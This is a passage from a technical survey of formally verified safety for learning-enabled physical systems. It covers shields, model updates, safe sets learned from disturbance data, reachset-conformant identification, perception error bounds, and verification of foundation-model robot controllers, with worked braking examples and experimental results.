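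Permanently removing models becomes a problem if the road changes. A vehicle may rule out low grip on dry tarmac and then have no accurate model left when it reaches ice. The safety theorem does not cover this case, because it requires one model to be accurate for the whole run. For tasks with several stages, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models at the start of each stage. They demonstrated this with a simulated car that crossed an intersection with another car in it and then met a pedestrian who might enter a crosswalk.

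Restoring the set works only if the car is then in a starting state covered by the proofs for the next stage. In the braking example, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s would have to be more than 25 m from the obstacle when it reached the new surface, even if it braked at once. It would also have to detect the change of surface. Sullivan and colleagues use the rain sensor that controls the windscreen wipers to trigger their estimator to widen its range again.

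### Generating the models and their proofs

Writing a separate proof for every candidate would take a lot of work. Fulton and Platzer reduce this work with verification-preserving model updates, which take a model and its proof and produce a changed model with its own proof. The proofs are scripts for the theorem prover KeYmaera X, so an update can edit the script along with the equations, and KeYmaera X can check the result.

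Most updates start with the equations of motion, which are assumptions about the world. The conditions on the controller's actions follow from those equations and the safety property, so the update can derive new conditions. One update adds an unknown disturbance to the acceleration, tightens the controller's conditions to allow for it, and adjusts the proof. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, so the controller has to keep clear of the whole circle instead of a single point. The simplest update replaces a symbol, such as the maximum braking rate, with a measured value.

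Another update needs no initial model. It takes a safety property and data from earlier runs, searches exhaustively for linear differential equations that fit the data, and derives a controller and a proof. The proof guarantees that the controller is safe for those equations, but not that the equations will still describe the machine in conditions absent from the data.

Fulton and Platzer recommend applying updates at design time, because computing new models and proofs is hard to do quickly enough while the machine is running. In *Safe AI for CPS*, they suggest applying every available update to every available model, and repeating this for a chosen number of rounds. This weakens the safety premise, because the engineer need not have written the accurate model as long as some sequence of updates leads to it. Starting from one model, five updates and three rounds could produce up to 156 models.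 A larger set is more likely to contain an accurate model, but the learner has to satisfy every controller monitor in the set, so it may have very few actions to choose from at first.

Fulton and Platzer tested the approach in a simulation of one car following another. An unknown factor multiplied the acceleration between the two cars. It stayed constant within each training episode but could change between episodes. They combined the updates for disturbances and measured values to generate candidate models with different factors. Over 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, model update learning had no crashes, while their earlier shield, Justified Speculative Control, had 204. Model update learning also collected much more reward.

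The comparison favours model update learning, because Justified Speculative Control had only one model, while the new method had a set of models designed to include the unknown factor. The result shows how much an accurate model helps, but does not test how likely an engineer is to have one. The experiment was also less closely tied to the proofs than a deployed system should be. Fulton and Platzer ran it in Python, approximated continuous motion with discrete steps, and translated the monitors by hand from the code that ModelPlex produced.

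### One proof for a continuum of behaviours

A finite set of exact values does not cover the values between them. Suppose the vehicle's gain is 0.8. Full braking for 0.2 s takes its speed from 10 m/s to 8.72 m/s, but the three models predict 8.4, 9.04 and 9.6 m/s. Exact monitors therefore reject all three models, even though the gap required for a gain of 0.6 would have been more than enough.

The engineer can cover the gains between the models' single values by letting each model allow a range. One model could allow any gain from 0.6 to 1, and another any gain from 0.25 up to 0.6. The lower end of each range determines the required gap, so the gaps are still 12.4 m and 27 m. Observing a gain of 0.8 rules out the lower range, so the vehicle can coast closer to the obstacle.

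A single inequality can also cover behaviour that keeps changing. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer let a disturbance push the car forwards or backwards, with a new value in each control period. If the forward push never exceeds W, and W is less than the braking rate B, the car can always stop in time from a gap of

d > v²/(2(B − W)).

With B at 8 m/s² and W at 2 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 8.33 m to stop, compared with 6.25 m if W were zero. The inequality covers every sequence of disturbances within the bounds.

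The worst case is not always at the same end of the range. A high gain makes a command to accelerate more dangerous, whereas a low gain weakens the brakes. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, handle both with one proof in which the bounds are variables. Adapted from their train example to the vehicle, the condition for accelerating is

d > vT + āT²/2 + (v + āT)²/(2b),

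where ā is the greatest acceleration that the command could produce and b is the weakest possible full braking. If the gain may be anywhere from 0.25 to 1, a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s requires a gap of 29.1 m. If measurements narrow the range to between 0.55 and 0.65, a gap of 14.0 m is enough. The controller can insert the new bounds without another proof, because the original one covers all their permitted values.

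This approach can even handle an unknown function. In another example, a train runs on track whose slope varies in a way the controller doesn't know. No finite list could contain every possible slope profile, but the proof needs only limits on the slope's effect and on how quickly that effect changes along the track. A measurement in one place then bounds the effect further ahead.

Worst-case bounds can make a machine safe but much less useful. Feng and colleagues compared learners whose bounds tightened during operation, learners whose shields kept the initial bounds, and learners with no shield. The table shows average returns, where a return is the total reward a learner collected. Returns are comparable only within a row.

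| Task | No shield | Tightening bounds | Fixed bounds | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither kind of shielded learner crashed in these simulations. On the irregular tracks, tightening the bounds recovered most of the return lost under the fixed bounds. The robot had to cross a river by a bridge at an unknown position, and could see the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. Fixed bounds were most limiting in this task, which the robot could not learn at all with them. With tightening bounds, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. Because these bounds come from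 noisy measurements, the guarantee is probabilistic. In the last three tasks, the permitted chance of failure was one in ten million per episode.

Ranges can also describe uncertain probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs shields for finite-state models whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a set estimated from data. Under mild assumptions, the shield permits exactly those policies that are safe for all transition probabilities in the set. If it blocks a policy that is safe on the real system, the uncertainty is therefore the reason, and only better data or stronger assumptions can make the shield less restrictive.

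A finite list of models is still useful when the possibilities differ in kind. In Feng and colleagues' aircraft task, the other aircraft either follows the collision-avoidance system's instructions or may do anything within its limits. Using a single worst-case bound would mean treating every aircraft as hostile. Their learner instead looks for evidence that the other aircraft is following instructions, and can use a gentler manoeuvre if it finds it.

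## Measuring how far the hardware departs from the model

A proof can allow for disturbances up to a chosen bound. If the bound is too small, the proof no longer applies to the real machine, but setting it too high makes the machine overcautious. To set the bound, engineers can run the machine, compare its motion with the model's predictions, and choose an uncertainty set that accounts for the differences.

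### A game against the worst disturbance

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, start with a rough model and put everything it leaves out into a single disturbance term, w(x), which depends on the state x. They assume limits on w(x) and look for the states from which a controller can avoid failure under any disturbance within those limits. They treat this as a two-player game in which the controller acts to keep the machine away from failure and the disturbance always pushes in the worst possible direction. A controller that avoids failure in this game is also safe against any milder disturbance.

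The solution is a function V(x), the closest the machine will ever come to failure from state x if both players make their best moves. For the braking vehicle, whose worst disturbance is a constant forward push W, V is the gap minus the stopping distance given earlier:

V = d − v²/(2(B − W)).

With B = 8 m/s² and W = 2 m/s², as before, the vehicle needs 8.33 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a gap of 10 m gives V = 1.67 m. The safe set consists of the states where V is not negative.

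Most machines have no such formula, so a computer solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation for V on a grid of states. The equation sets V at each state to the smaller of the distance to failure now and the value of V a moment later, assuming the best control action and the worst disturbance. The computer applies this rule across the grid until the values stop changing.

The result limits a learner much as a shield does. The learner may take any action while V is positive. When V reaches zero, a safe controller takes over and chooses the action that raises V the most in the worst case.

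The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and four need 100 million. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai cite a computation that took three days for four variables, and they consider exact solutions intractable above five. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to methods that split a machine into loosely connected parts. They tested only vertical flight, which has two variables, altitude and vertical speed.

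### Learning the bound in flight

Fisac and colleagues estimate the limits on w(x) from the machine's own motion:

1. They subtract the acceleration that the model predicts from the measured acceleration. The remainder is a sample of the disturbance in that state.
2. They fit a Gaussian process to the samples. This is a statistical model which assumes that similar states have similar disturbances. It gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every state, and the standard deviation grows with distance from the data.
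3. In each state, they take the interval that contains the disturbance with 95% probability as the bound.
4. They solve the game with these bounds, which gives V and the safe controller.
5. While the machine runs, they use each new measurement to recalculate the probability that the disturbance in the current state lies inside the bound. If it drops below a chosen threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if V is positive.

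Suppose that near the floor the estimated disturbance is 0.3 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s². The 95% bound then runs from −0.48 to 1.08 m/s². If new measurements raise the estimate to 0.9 m/s² and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability that the disturbance lies inside the old bound falls from 95% to 68%. With a threshold of 80%, the safe controller would take over.

The 95% applies to each state separately, so the probability that the bound is right everywhere is lower. But it doesn't have to be right everywhere. Fisac and colleagues proved that if it holds in all the states where V equals 1 m, for example, a machine that starts with a larger V can keep V from ever falling below 1 m. Checking this condition during flight is difficult because the numerical methods they considered could handle only about 25 states at once. They therefore used the simpler check in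 step 5, which guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at that moment.

The experiments used quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors, that were learning to follow a changing target altitude indoors. The aircraft had to avoid the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. In the first test, the disturbance bound was fixed at ±1.5 m/s², and the learner started with all its parameters at zero. It therefore commanded no thrust, and the quadrotor fell. At the edge of the safe set, the safe controller applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. The learner continued to fail for a while, partly because the interventions kept it from observing the results of its own commands. The quadrotor climbed after about 40 seconds and roughly followed the target after about 60, without crashing.

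In the second test, the quadrotor replaced the fixed bound with one learned from its own flight. The first update used only 10 seconds of data and made the safe set too large. The quadrotor then measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the online check repeatedly switched to the safe controller, which kept the aircraft away from the floor. The next update used 20 seconds of data and produced a safe set of intermediate size, and the check no longer had to intervene. A bound learned from too little data can therefore be more dangerous than the cautious guess it replaces.

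In the third test, the researchers introduced a disturbance that the quadrotor had never met. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. Without the online check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, even though its bound of ±2 m/s² had been ample in still air. With the check, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. The set-up was favourable because the airflow was strongest near the floor. The quadrotor met the weaker part first, and climbing took it away from both the fan and the floor.

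The analysis assumes that the disturbance doesn't depend on the control action. Shih and colleagues object that robot arms easily violate this assumption. If an arm lifts an object of unknown mass, for example, the error in the predicted acceleration depends on how hard the motors push. Fisac and colleagues say that their theory can be adapted to such cases. Shih and colleagues instead train a safety policy for many possible masses. At runtime, they estimate the mass and predict where the policy would lead. Their method works for machines with more state variables, but the safe set is only approximate, and they tested the method only in simulation.

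### Enclosing every recording

Another approach looks for the smallest uncertainty set with which the model can account for all the recordings. Its goal is reachset conformance, a condition that Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset conformance testing of hybrid automata*, introduced to transfer safety properties from a model to a real system. A test case m consists of a starting state and a planned sequence of inputs. If Yₖ is the set of outputs that a system can produce at time step k, the model is reachset conformant when

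Yₖ(machine) ⊆ Yₖ(model), for every test case m and every step k.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. It is sufficient because the machine then cannot produce any output that the model cannot reach. It is necessary because, if the machine could produce some output at step k that the model cannot, the property "this output never occurs at step k" would be true of the model but false of the machine. A particular property may still hold without conformance, as it does when the brakes are stronger than the model assumes.

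Reachset conformance considers each time step separately, so a model can satisfy it without being able to reproduce any recording from start to finish. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) fitted models of this kind to a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. On average, the models enclosed more than 90% of new recordings step by step, but reproduced none of them from start to finish.

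This matters for shields because Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem assumes that the model allows every transition the machine makes. Simulation conformance matches this assumption by requiring the model to reproduce each observed step from one state to the next. It requires measurements of the full state, and it made the reachable sets for the simulated quadrotor about two-thirds wider.

As an example of identification, suppose the model predicts that the vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², so its speed should fall from 10 m/s to 8.6 m/s in 0.2 s. In three recordings, the final speeds are 8.50, 8.58 and 8.72 m/s, which correspond to decelerations of 7.5, 7.1 and 6.4 m/s². The smallest interval containing all three decelerations is 6.4 to 7.5 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.2 s, a proof for the weakest braking in this interval requires a gap of 9.81 m at 10 m/s.

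Real machines have many sources of error, so a recording often has more than one explanation. A high speed reading, for example, could come from weak brakes or from the speed sensor. Lützow and Althoff resolve this by optimisation. They give each uncertainty set a fixed shape and an adjustable size, then choose the sizes that make the model's reachable sets as small as possible while still enclosing every measurement. If the equations of motion are known, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The method can also estimate unknown parameters or learn the equations from data, but it may then find a good solution rather than the best one.

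### Conformant models of real robots

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, applied this approach to a real robot arm with six joints. They sampled its motion every 4 ms for 33 minutes and 20 seconds and treated each sample as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 test cases per joint. More complete models needed smaller disturbance sets. For the first joint, a model of the robot's motion alone needed an acceleration disturbance of ±2.2 rad/s². Adding the communication delay and the software that estimates joint speeds to the model reduced this to ±0.76 rad/s².

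Liu and colleagues then used each model to choose new controller settings. The simplest models led to settings so aggressive that the real robot became unstable, and enclosing its new motion required disturbance sets too large for any acceptable controller. These models had enclosed all the original recordings because the original controller used much gentler settings, which kept the effects of the delay they left out small enough to pass as disturbances. Liu and colleagues also point out that reachset conformance doesn't transfer stability from a model to a robot.

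Their solution is to identify a model, choose a controller, run the robot and check whether the new data fit the model. If not, they add the new data to the recordings and start again. The most complete model passed this check after one round on all six joints.

As training changes a learning controller's policy, the machine may begin to move in ways that earlier recordings do not contain. An engineer who measured the model's uncertainty under an early policy therefore has to check it again under later ones.

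Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, tested how far a conformant model holds beyond the recordings used to identify it. They had a real robot with three joints hit a wooden board and lift off again, and identified a model from ten recordings at impact speeds of 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The model also enclosed every measurement from 15 further recordings at speeds in between. It failed at 0.25 m/s because the stronger impact tilted the robot's mounting, which the earlier recordings did not capture.

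Adding one recording at 0.25 m/s was enough for the model to enclose the other measurements at that speed, but the allowance for errors in the force reading during contact grew from ±154 N to ±240 N. The wider allowance makes the model much less useful for proving that the contact force stays below a limit such as Tang and Althoff's example of 300 N.

They also added one recording from a second, longer robot to the original ten. The new model enclosed most measurements from both machines. In tests at 0.1 m/s, however, the second robot's position left the reachable set by up to 0.2 mm for 0.05 s. A slightly larger set would cover this, but an engineer could not have determined how much larger from the original recordings.

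### What a finite number of recordings can establish

Identification produces a model that encloses the recorded behavior, but the safety proof requires one that encloses everything the machine will do. Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that a finite number of samples cannot prove conformance in general. The samples can only show that the model conforms to them.

Statistics can give the probability that a new measurement will fall within the model's uncertainty set. Suppose an engineer records 99 disturbances and uses the range from the smallest to the largest as the uncertainty set. Suppose also that the next disturbance arises independently under the same conditions. If no two values are equal, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the largest, and likewise the smallest, so the new one is the largest with probability 1/100 and the smallest with probability 1/100. It therefore falls outside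 the recorded range with probability 2/100, whatever the distribution of the disturbances.

That may be acceptable for a single event, but a machine that runs all day meets many disturbances. The range covers the next 100 only if the largest and smallest of all 199 values are both among the first 99. The probability of this is (99 × 98)/(199 × 198), or about 25%, so there is about a 75% chance that at least one new disturbance falls outside. Reducing the risk for a single disturbance to one in a million would take about two million recordings. Even then, the calculation would not limit how far outside the range a new value might fall.

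Lützow and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole models. If an engineer uses n recordings to set p adjustable sizes, the model is conformant for a new recording with an average probability of at least

1 − p/(n + 1).

The range in the example has two adjustable ends, so 99 recordings again give 98%. This figure is an average over all the batches of recordings the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky batch can do worse. A second formula bounds the probability of an unlucky batch. For a pendulum model with five adjustable sizes, 500 recordings leave less than a one-in-a-million chance that coverage is below 95%. Raising the coverage to 98% with the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

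Another test of the method used data from a large KUKA industrial robot, with batches of 200 half-second recordings to set seven sizes. The formula guarantees an average coverage of about 97%, and the models reproduced about 98% of new recordings. This is a good result for the method but falls far short of what a safety-critical machine needs. If 2% of half-second periods depart from the model, that is 144 periods every hour. Most would be harmless, but the safety proof does not apply during any of them.

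These guarantees assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, but they require independent recordings from the distribution the machine will meet in use. Liu and colleagues' 497,880 test cases overlap almost completely, so an engineer cannot put that number into the formula and claim nearly perfect coverage. The guarantees also apply to the measured signals, not the true ones, so they do not reveal a constant sensor error.

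### When the machine changes after the measurement

Lützow and colleagues state that their guarantees do not hold under changed operating conditions. Suppose the engineer measures decelerations between 6.4 and 7.5 m/s² when the vehicle weighs 1,500 kg. The vehicle later carries another 300 kg and brakes with the same force, so its weakest deceleration falls to 5.33 m/s². If it keeps the proved gap of 9.81 m, it hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. More recordings of the empty vehicle would not have corrected this error.

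An engineer can prepare for changes in load by including a fully loaded vehicle in the recordings or by making the mass a variable in the proof. Wear is gradual, so the machine can track it. Fisac and colleagues suggest treating time as another variable in the Gaussian process, which gives recent measurements more weight than old ones. But this also reduces the influence of rare events as they age, so an extreme disturbance from last winter may have little effect on the bound by the next winter.

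Replacing a part doesn't always require measuring the whole machine again. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, whether the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. The statistical guarantee also holds for the combined model, so the complete system needs no separate identification experiment. The paper also describes ways to update a model after a design change, and applies the approach to a car's brake system. The guarantee still depends on testing each part under the conditions it will meet in the assembled machine.

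Weather can change too quickly for new measurements and a new safety analysis. Calculating a new safe set took about two seconds even for the quadrotor's two state variables, and a car at 10 m/s travels 20 m in that time. A fast online check can respond sooner, but it helps only if it can detect the mismatch while the machine can still avoid an unsafe state. This was possible for the quadrotor near the fan but not for the vehicle in the wet-road example.

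The safe controller also depends on the model. When the online check fails, the controller takes the action that is safest under the very model now in doubt. Full thrust is probably right for a quadrotor near the floor, and full braking for a car facing an obstacle, even if the model is inaccurate. But when an aircraft must either climb or descend, a wrong model could lead the controller to choose the wrong direction.

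An engineer can gain some time by keeping a reserve, so that the safe controller takes over before V reaches zero. In the example with the heavier vehicle, about 1.6 m of extra gap would have prevented the collision. But to choose that gap, the engineer would have had to know roughly how much weight to expect, so the reserve is itself a bound that someone has to justify.

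## Uncertainties that are hard to list in advance

A safety proof needs limits that someone can state and justify, such as the weakest braking or an obstacle's top speed. Some quantities are hard to bound this way, for one of two reasons.

Sometimes nobody knows a bound on the uncertainty. A camera system may misjudge the distance to the car ahead by 1 m in sunshine and by much more in fog, and no theory of neural networks gives a maximum error. In other cases, a sound bound exists but rules out almost everything the machine could do. A pedestrian cannot enter the road faster than a person can run, but a car that allows for every pedestrian running into the road has to drive very slowly.

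Better measurements or a simpler sensor may supply a missing bound, but they don't help when the only sound bound is too wide because the pedestrian really could step out. The engineer then has to change the machine or its surroundings, or accept a guarantee that holds only with some probability. An engineer with no bound on a camera's errors could also assume that an obstacle might be anywhere, which is sound but means the car can never move.

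### Proofs that start from a camera image

In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) point out that proofs usually assume the software has the position of every relevant object, at least to within some error. A real car has to work out these positions from cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They first tried to solve this problem in the video game Road Runner. Their software found the dangerous objects, a car and a coyote, by comparing the screen with stored pictures, and a monitor blocked unsafe moves.

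Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to detect the objects instead. They trained it on artificial images made by pasting a picture of each dangerous object onto a background at different positions and angles. At each step, the detector turns the current image into a list of positions, and the controller monitor checks the learner's action against that list. If the action fails the check, the system picks a safe action at random. The learner still receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that the detector cannot recognise.

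They proved that the learner visits only safe states if the detector places every dangerous object within a distance ε of its true position. Like the earlier theorems about shields, this one needs an accurate model and a safe action in every state. In their braking example, the monitor subtracts ε from the measured gap, then applies the condition for accelerating from the vehicle's control envelope. The learner never reached an unsafe state in four simulated environments, including a cruise control task.

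These environments were visually simple, and the theorem gives no way to find ε for a real camera. Hunt and colleagues consider their assumptions mild for most practical systems, which is plausible when a detector finds an object but misplaces it slightly. If the detector misses the object altogether, no value of ε covers the error.

Even accurate positions may not be enough. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recount that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and later as a bicycle, and switched between these labels several times. It therefore never determined where she was heading, a failure that a bound on the error in her position would not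 have covered.

### A verified racing car in a real corridor

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) used a real one-tenth-scale racing car, which steers through corridors using only lidar, to test a proof that assumed idealised sensing. Their model combined equations for the car's motion with a geometric rule for the sensor, in which each laser ray returns the distance to the first wall in its path, up to 5 m.

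They trained neural networks in this model by reinforcement learning, and a program called Verisig calculated the car's reachable set under each network. The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide and drives for seven seconds, through one right-angled turn. The safety property is that it never comes within 0.3 m of a wall. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40, because when the car's position is uncertain, a single ray might hit either of two walls, and the program has to follow every possibility separately. They trained 12 networks that used 21 rays each and proved the property for ten.

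They then drove the real car in a corridor of the same dimensions, with ten runs per network. Some surfaces reflected the laser away, so the lidar registered open space. The team did one set of runs with most of these surfaces covered and another in the unmodified corridor. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, an easier standard than the 0.3 m clearance in the proof.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified corridor |
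|---|---|---|
| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two unverified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The crashes don't contradict the proofs, because the model contained no missing rays. The crashes that still occurred with the surfaces covered came from lidar faults that the team could not eliminate. In the covered corridor, the two unverified networks did at least as well as the verified ones, which gives little support to Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving when no reflections occurred. Covering the surfaces made a much clearer difference than verification did. Verified networks also varied widely in the unmodified corridor, where one crashed in all ten runs and five drove safely in nine out of ten.

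A wider error bound would not have solved the problem. More than 90% of the rays that returned normally were within 5 cm of the model's prediction. But a missing ray looks like open space no matter how close the wall is. If the proof allowed every ray to go missing, the car could receive the same scan in front of a wall as in an empty corridor, and no steering rule based on the scan could be safe.

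A proof could instead allow for a limited number of missing rays. Ivanov and colleagues produced similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn, but the learning algorithms they used could not train a network to handle the missing rays. The proof would also not apply if a shinier corridor caused more rays to go missing than it allowed for.

### Error bounds that change with the conditions

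One bound for all conditions has to be wide enough for the worst of them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) lets the bound vary. It studies a simulated cruise control system in which neural networks estimate the distance to the car ahead and the car's position in its lane. Rain and fog made the estimates worse, and in one scene the system did not detect the car ahead at all.

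Their method builds on a perception contract, which gives the set of readings that the networks might produce in each true state. Since a moving car doesn't know its true state, the method finds all the states that could have produced the current reading. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these. For example, if a reading of 20 m in fog could mean any gap from 14 to 23 m, the car brakes as if the gap were 14 m.

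Constant braking would also be safe, so Miao and colleagues checked how much the correction slowed the system. They tested it in 45 scenarios where the original system had violated safety. It made 33 of them safe, and completion times in the corrected scenarios rose by only 2.8% on average. They suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the sets they had learned from data did not contain every error. Their method also relies on experts to name the environmental conditions that matter.

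Perception errors also depend on the machine's own state. Images blur at high speed, and lidar rays reflect away at particular angles. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and estimates a separate error bound for each, so a few regions with large errors don't widen the bound everywhere. For a small racing car with lidar, this gave much smaller reachable sets than a bound that varied only with time. The paper uses statistical bounds because a worst-case bound may require strong assumptions. The statistical bounds hold with a chosen probability for runs that resemble the recorded ones.

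A shield can use such estimates. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception system outputs a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. The case study is a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The chosen probability applies to each observation separately, so over a long run the set is likely to miss the true state at least once, as with the statistical bounds on disturbances.

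### Keeping the foundation model out of the proof

No existing tool can verify a network as large as a foundation model, which is a neural network pretrained on broad data. But some safety properties need very little perception. A robot doesn't have to recognise a chair to avoid driving into it. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) uses this to bring some verification to robots controlled by foundation models.

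The FEARL system splits the policy in two. The foundation model reduces the camera images and a written instruction to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module uses this list and readings from a simple sensor, such as 11 lidar distances, to choose the action. The module has only two layers of 32 neurons, so verification tools can analyse it.

The safety rules forbid certain actions for certain sensor readings, such as driving forward when there is an obstacle just ahead. The tool looks for regions of the module's inputs in which the module obeys the rules, whatever numbers the foundation model sends. A hallucination in the foundation model therefore cannot make the module break a rule in those regions. Outside those regions, a shield checks each action while the robot runs.

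Corsi and colleagues tried this on a real wheeled robot that navigated indoors. They certified 77.1% of the safety module's input domain. Over 18 episodes with the shield, the robot had no collisions and succeeded in 61.1% of its tasks. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. In a simulated version with a different foundation model, however, the shield reduced the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2% while removing all violations.

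Eighteen episodes without a collision are too few to show that collisions are rare, because at 95% confidence the true collision rate could still be as high as about 15%. The 77.1% is a share of the possible inputs, not of the robot's operating time. The certificate is also statistical. It gives 97.6% confidence that the module breaks a rule in no more than 0.5% of the certified region.

The rules connect sensor readings to actions and contain no equations of motion. This suits a slow indoor robot, which can usually avoid an obstacle by turning on the spot. A car at 10 m/s would also need a proof about its stopping distance. Corsi and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on properly calibrated sensors, but even a calibrated lidar can miss a reflective wall, as the racing car's did. The rules would then permit driving forward. FEARL also leaves out hazards that simple sensors cannot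 detect, such as a glass cup too close to the edge of a table.

### Guards that rely on learned perception

FEARL works because its safety rules need only lidar distances. Bloomfield and Rushby consider machines for which simple sensors are not enough. Their term "guard" covers any component that checks another at runtime, including shields. A guard can test an action against well-understood physics, but it also needs a picture of the machine's surroundings. Ordinary navigation equipment provides this for a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace, but a self-driving car can build only a crude picture of traffic without machine learning.

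A guard with learned perception can recognise hazards earlier and respond more gently, but nobody yet knows how to assure that its perception is accurate. A simpler guard, such as automatic emergency braking, is easier to assure, but it acts abruptly and covers fewer hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

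Bloomfield and Rushby accept that adding a second, separately built perception system generally improves reliability, but they see no feasible way to confirm that the two systems fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. But some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so both may fail at once.

They recommend combining the two kinds of guard. Suppose a car's main system sees an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A simple emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. A safety system between the two, with its own learned perception, treats the object as an unknown obstruction and changes lanes early. The emergency system then rarely has to act. The case for safety still depends on the emergency system covering all the serious hazards, but not on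 the learned parts.

Changing a system's surroundings can be easier than improving its guard. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track doesn't need sophisticated perception.

### Contact, people and surprises

Contact can turn small errors in position into large errors in force. Suppose a robot presses a tool against a surface whose position it knows to within 1 mm. The force is uncertain by 2 N if the surface is foam that yields 1 mm for every 2 N, but by 200 N if it is a metal plate that yields 1 mm for every 200 N. An engineer who doesn't know the material has to allow for metal, and the robot may then be unable to press firmly on anything. Measurements can narrow the range, but only for similar contacts, as Tang and Althoff found when a slightly faster impact no longer fitted their model.

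Soft objects are also hard to describe. If an engineer models a towel as a grid of 20 by 20 points, each with three coordinates and three velocities, the model has 2,400 variables. The towel's reach is still easy to bound, because a towel 60 cm long, held along one edge, cannot reach much more than 60 cm from the gripper. If the gripper stays well beyond that distance from a lit stove, the towel cannot touch the flame, but the robot cannot wipe the counter beside the stove either.

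Human behaviour poses the same difficulty. A pedestrian who stands 1 m from a car's path and can step towards it at 2 m/s could be in the path within 0.5 s. If the car has to be stationary by then, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking of 8 m/s², it can drive at no more than 2.4 m/s, or about 9 km/h. Drivers routinely pass pedestrians much faster than this because they expect them to stay on the pavement. That expectation is usually right, but it does not bound what a pedestrian can do, so a car that relies on it needs an estimate of how often it is wrong.

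Such an estimate can also go out of date. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. A safety record from the early years would then overstate the vehicles' later safety.

Events that nobody thought of are harder still. A bound on disturbances can cover some of them, such as a gust of wind or a pothole, without naming them. But others have effects that the model cannot express. A proof about stopping distance, for example, does not cover what a car should do once a person is under it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention such a case, in which a pedestrian was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise self-driving taxi, and doubt that any test set would have included it.

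Engineers can add each such case to the model after it happens, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers consider more of them.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof to much more capable and general AI systems. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

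Critics argue that the world is so complicated that safety proofs will cover only rough approximations of it, and only for short periods. Nobody has a complete set of usable rules for biology or human behaviour, and even a perfect set would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

Supporters reply that a world model only has to be a sound over-approximation, which means that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly much more. A proof that covers every braking deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s² doesn't require a theory of rubber or a measurement of the road's texture. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for conservative over-approximation wherever feasible. For people, they suggest that the model include a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check each one.

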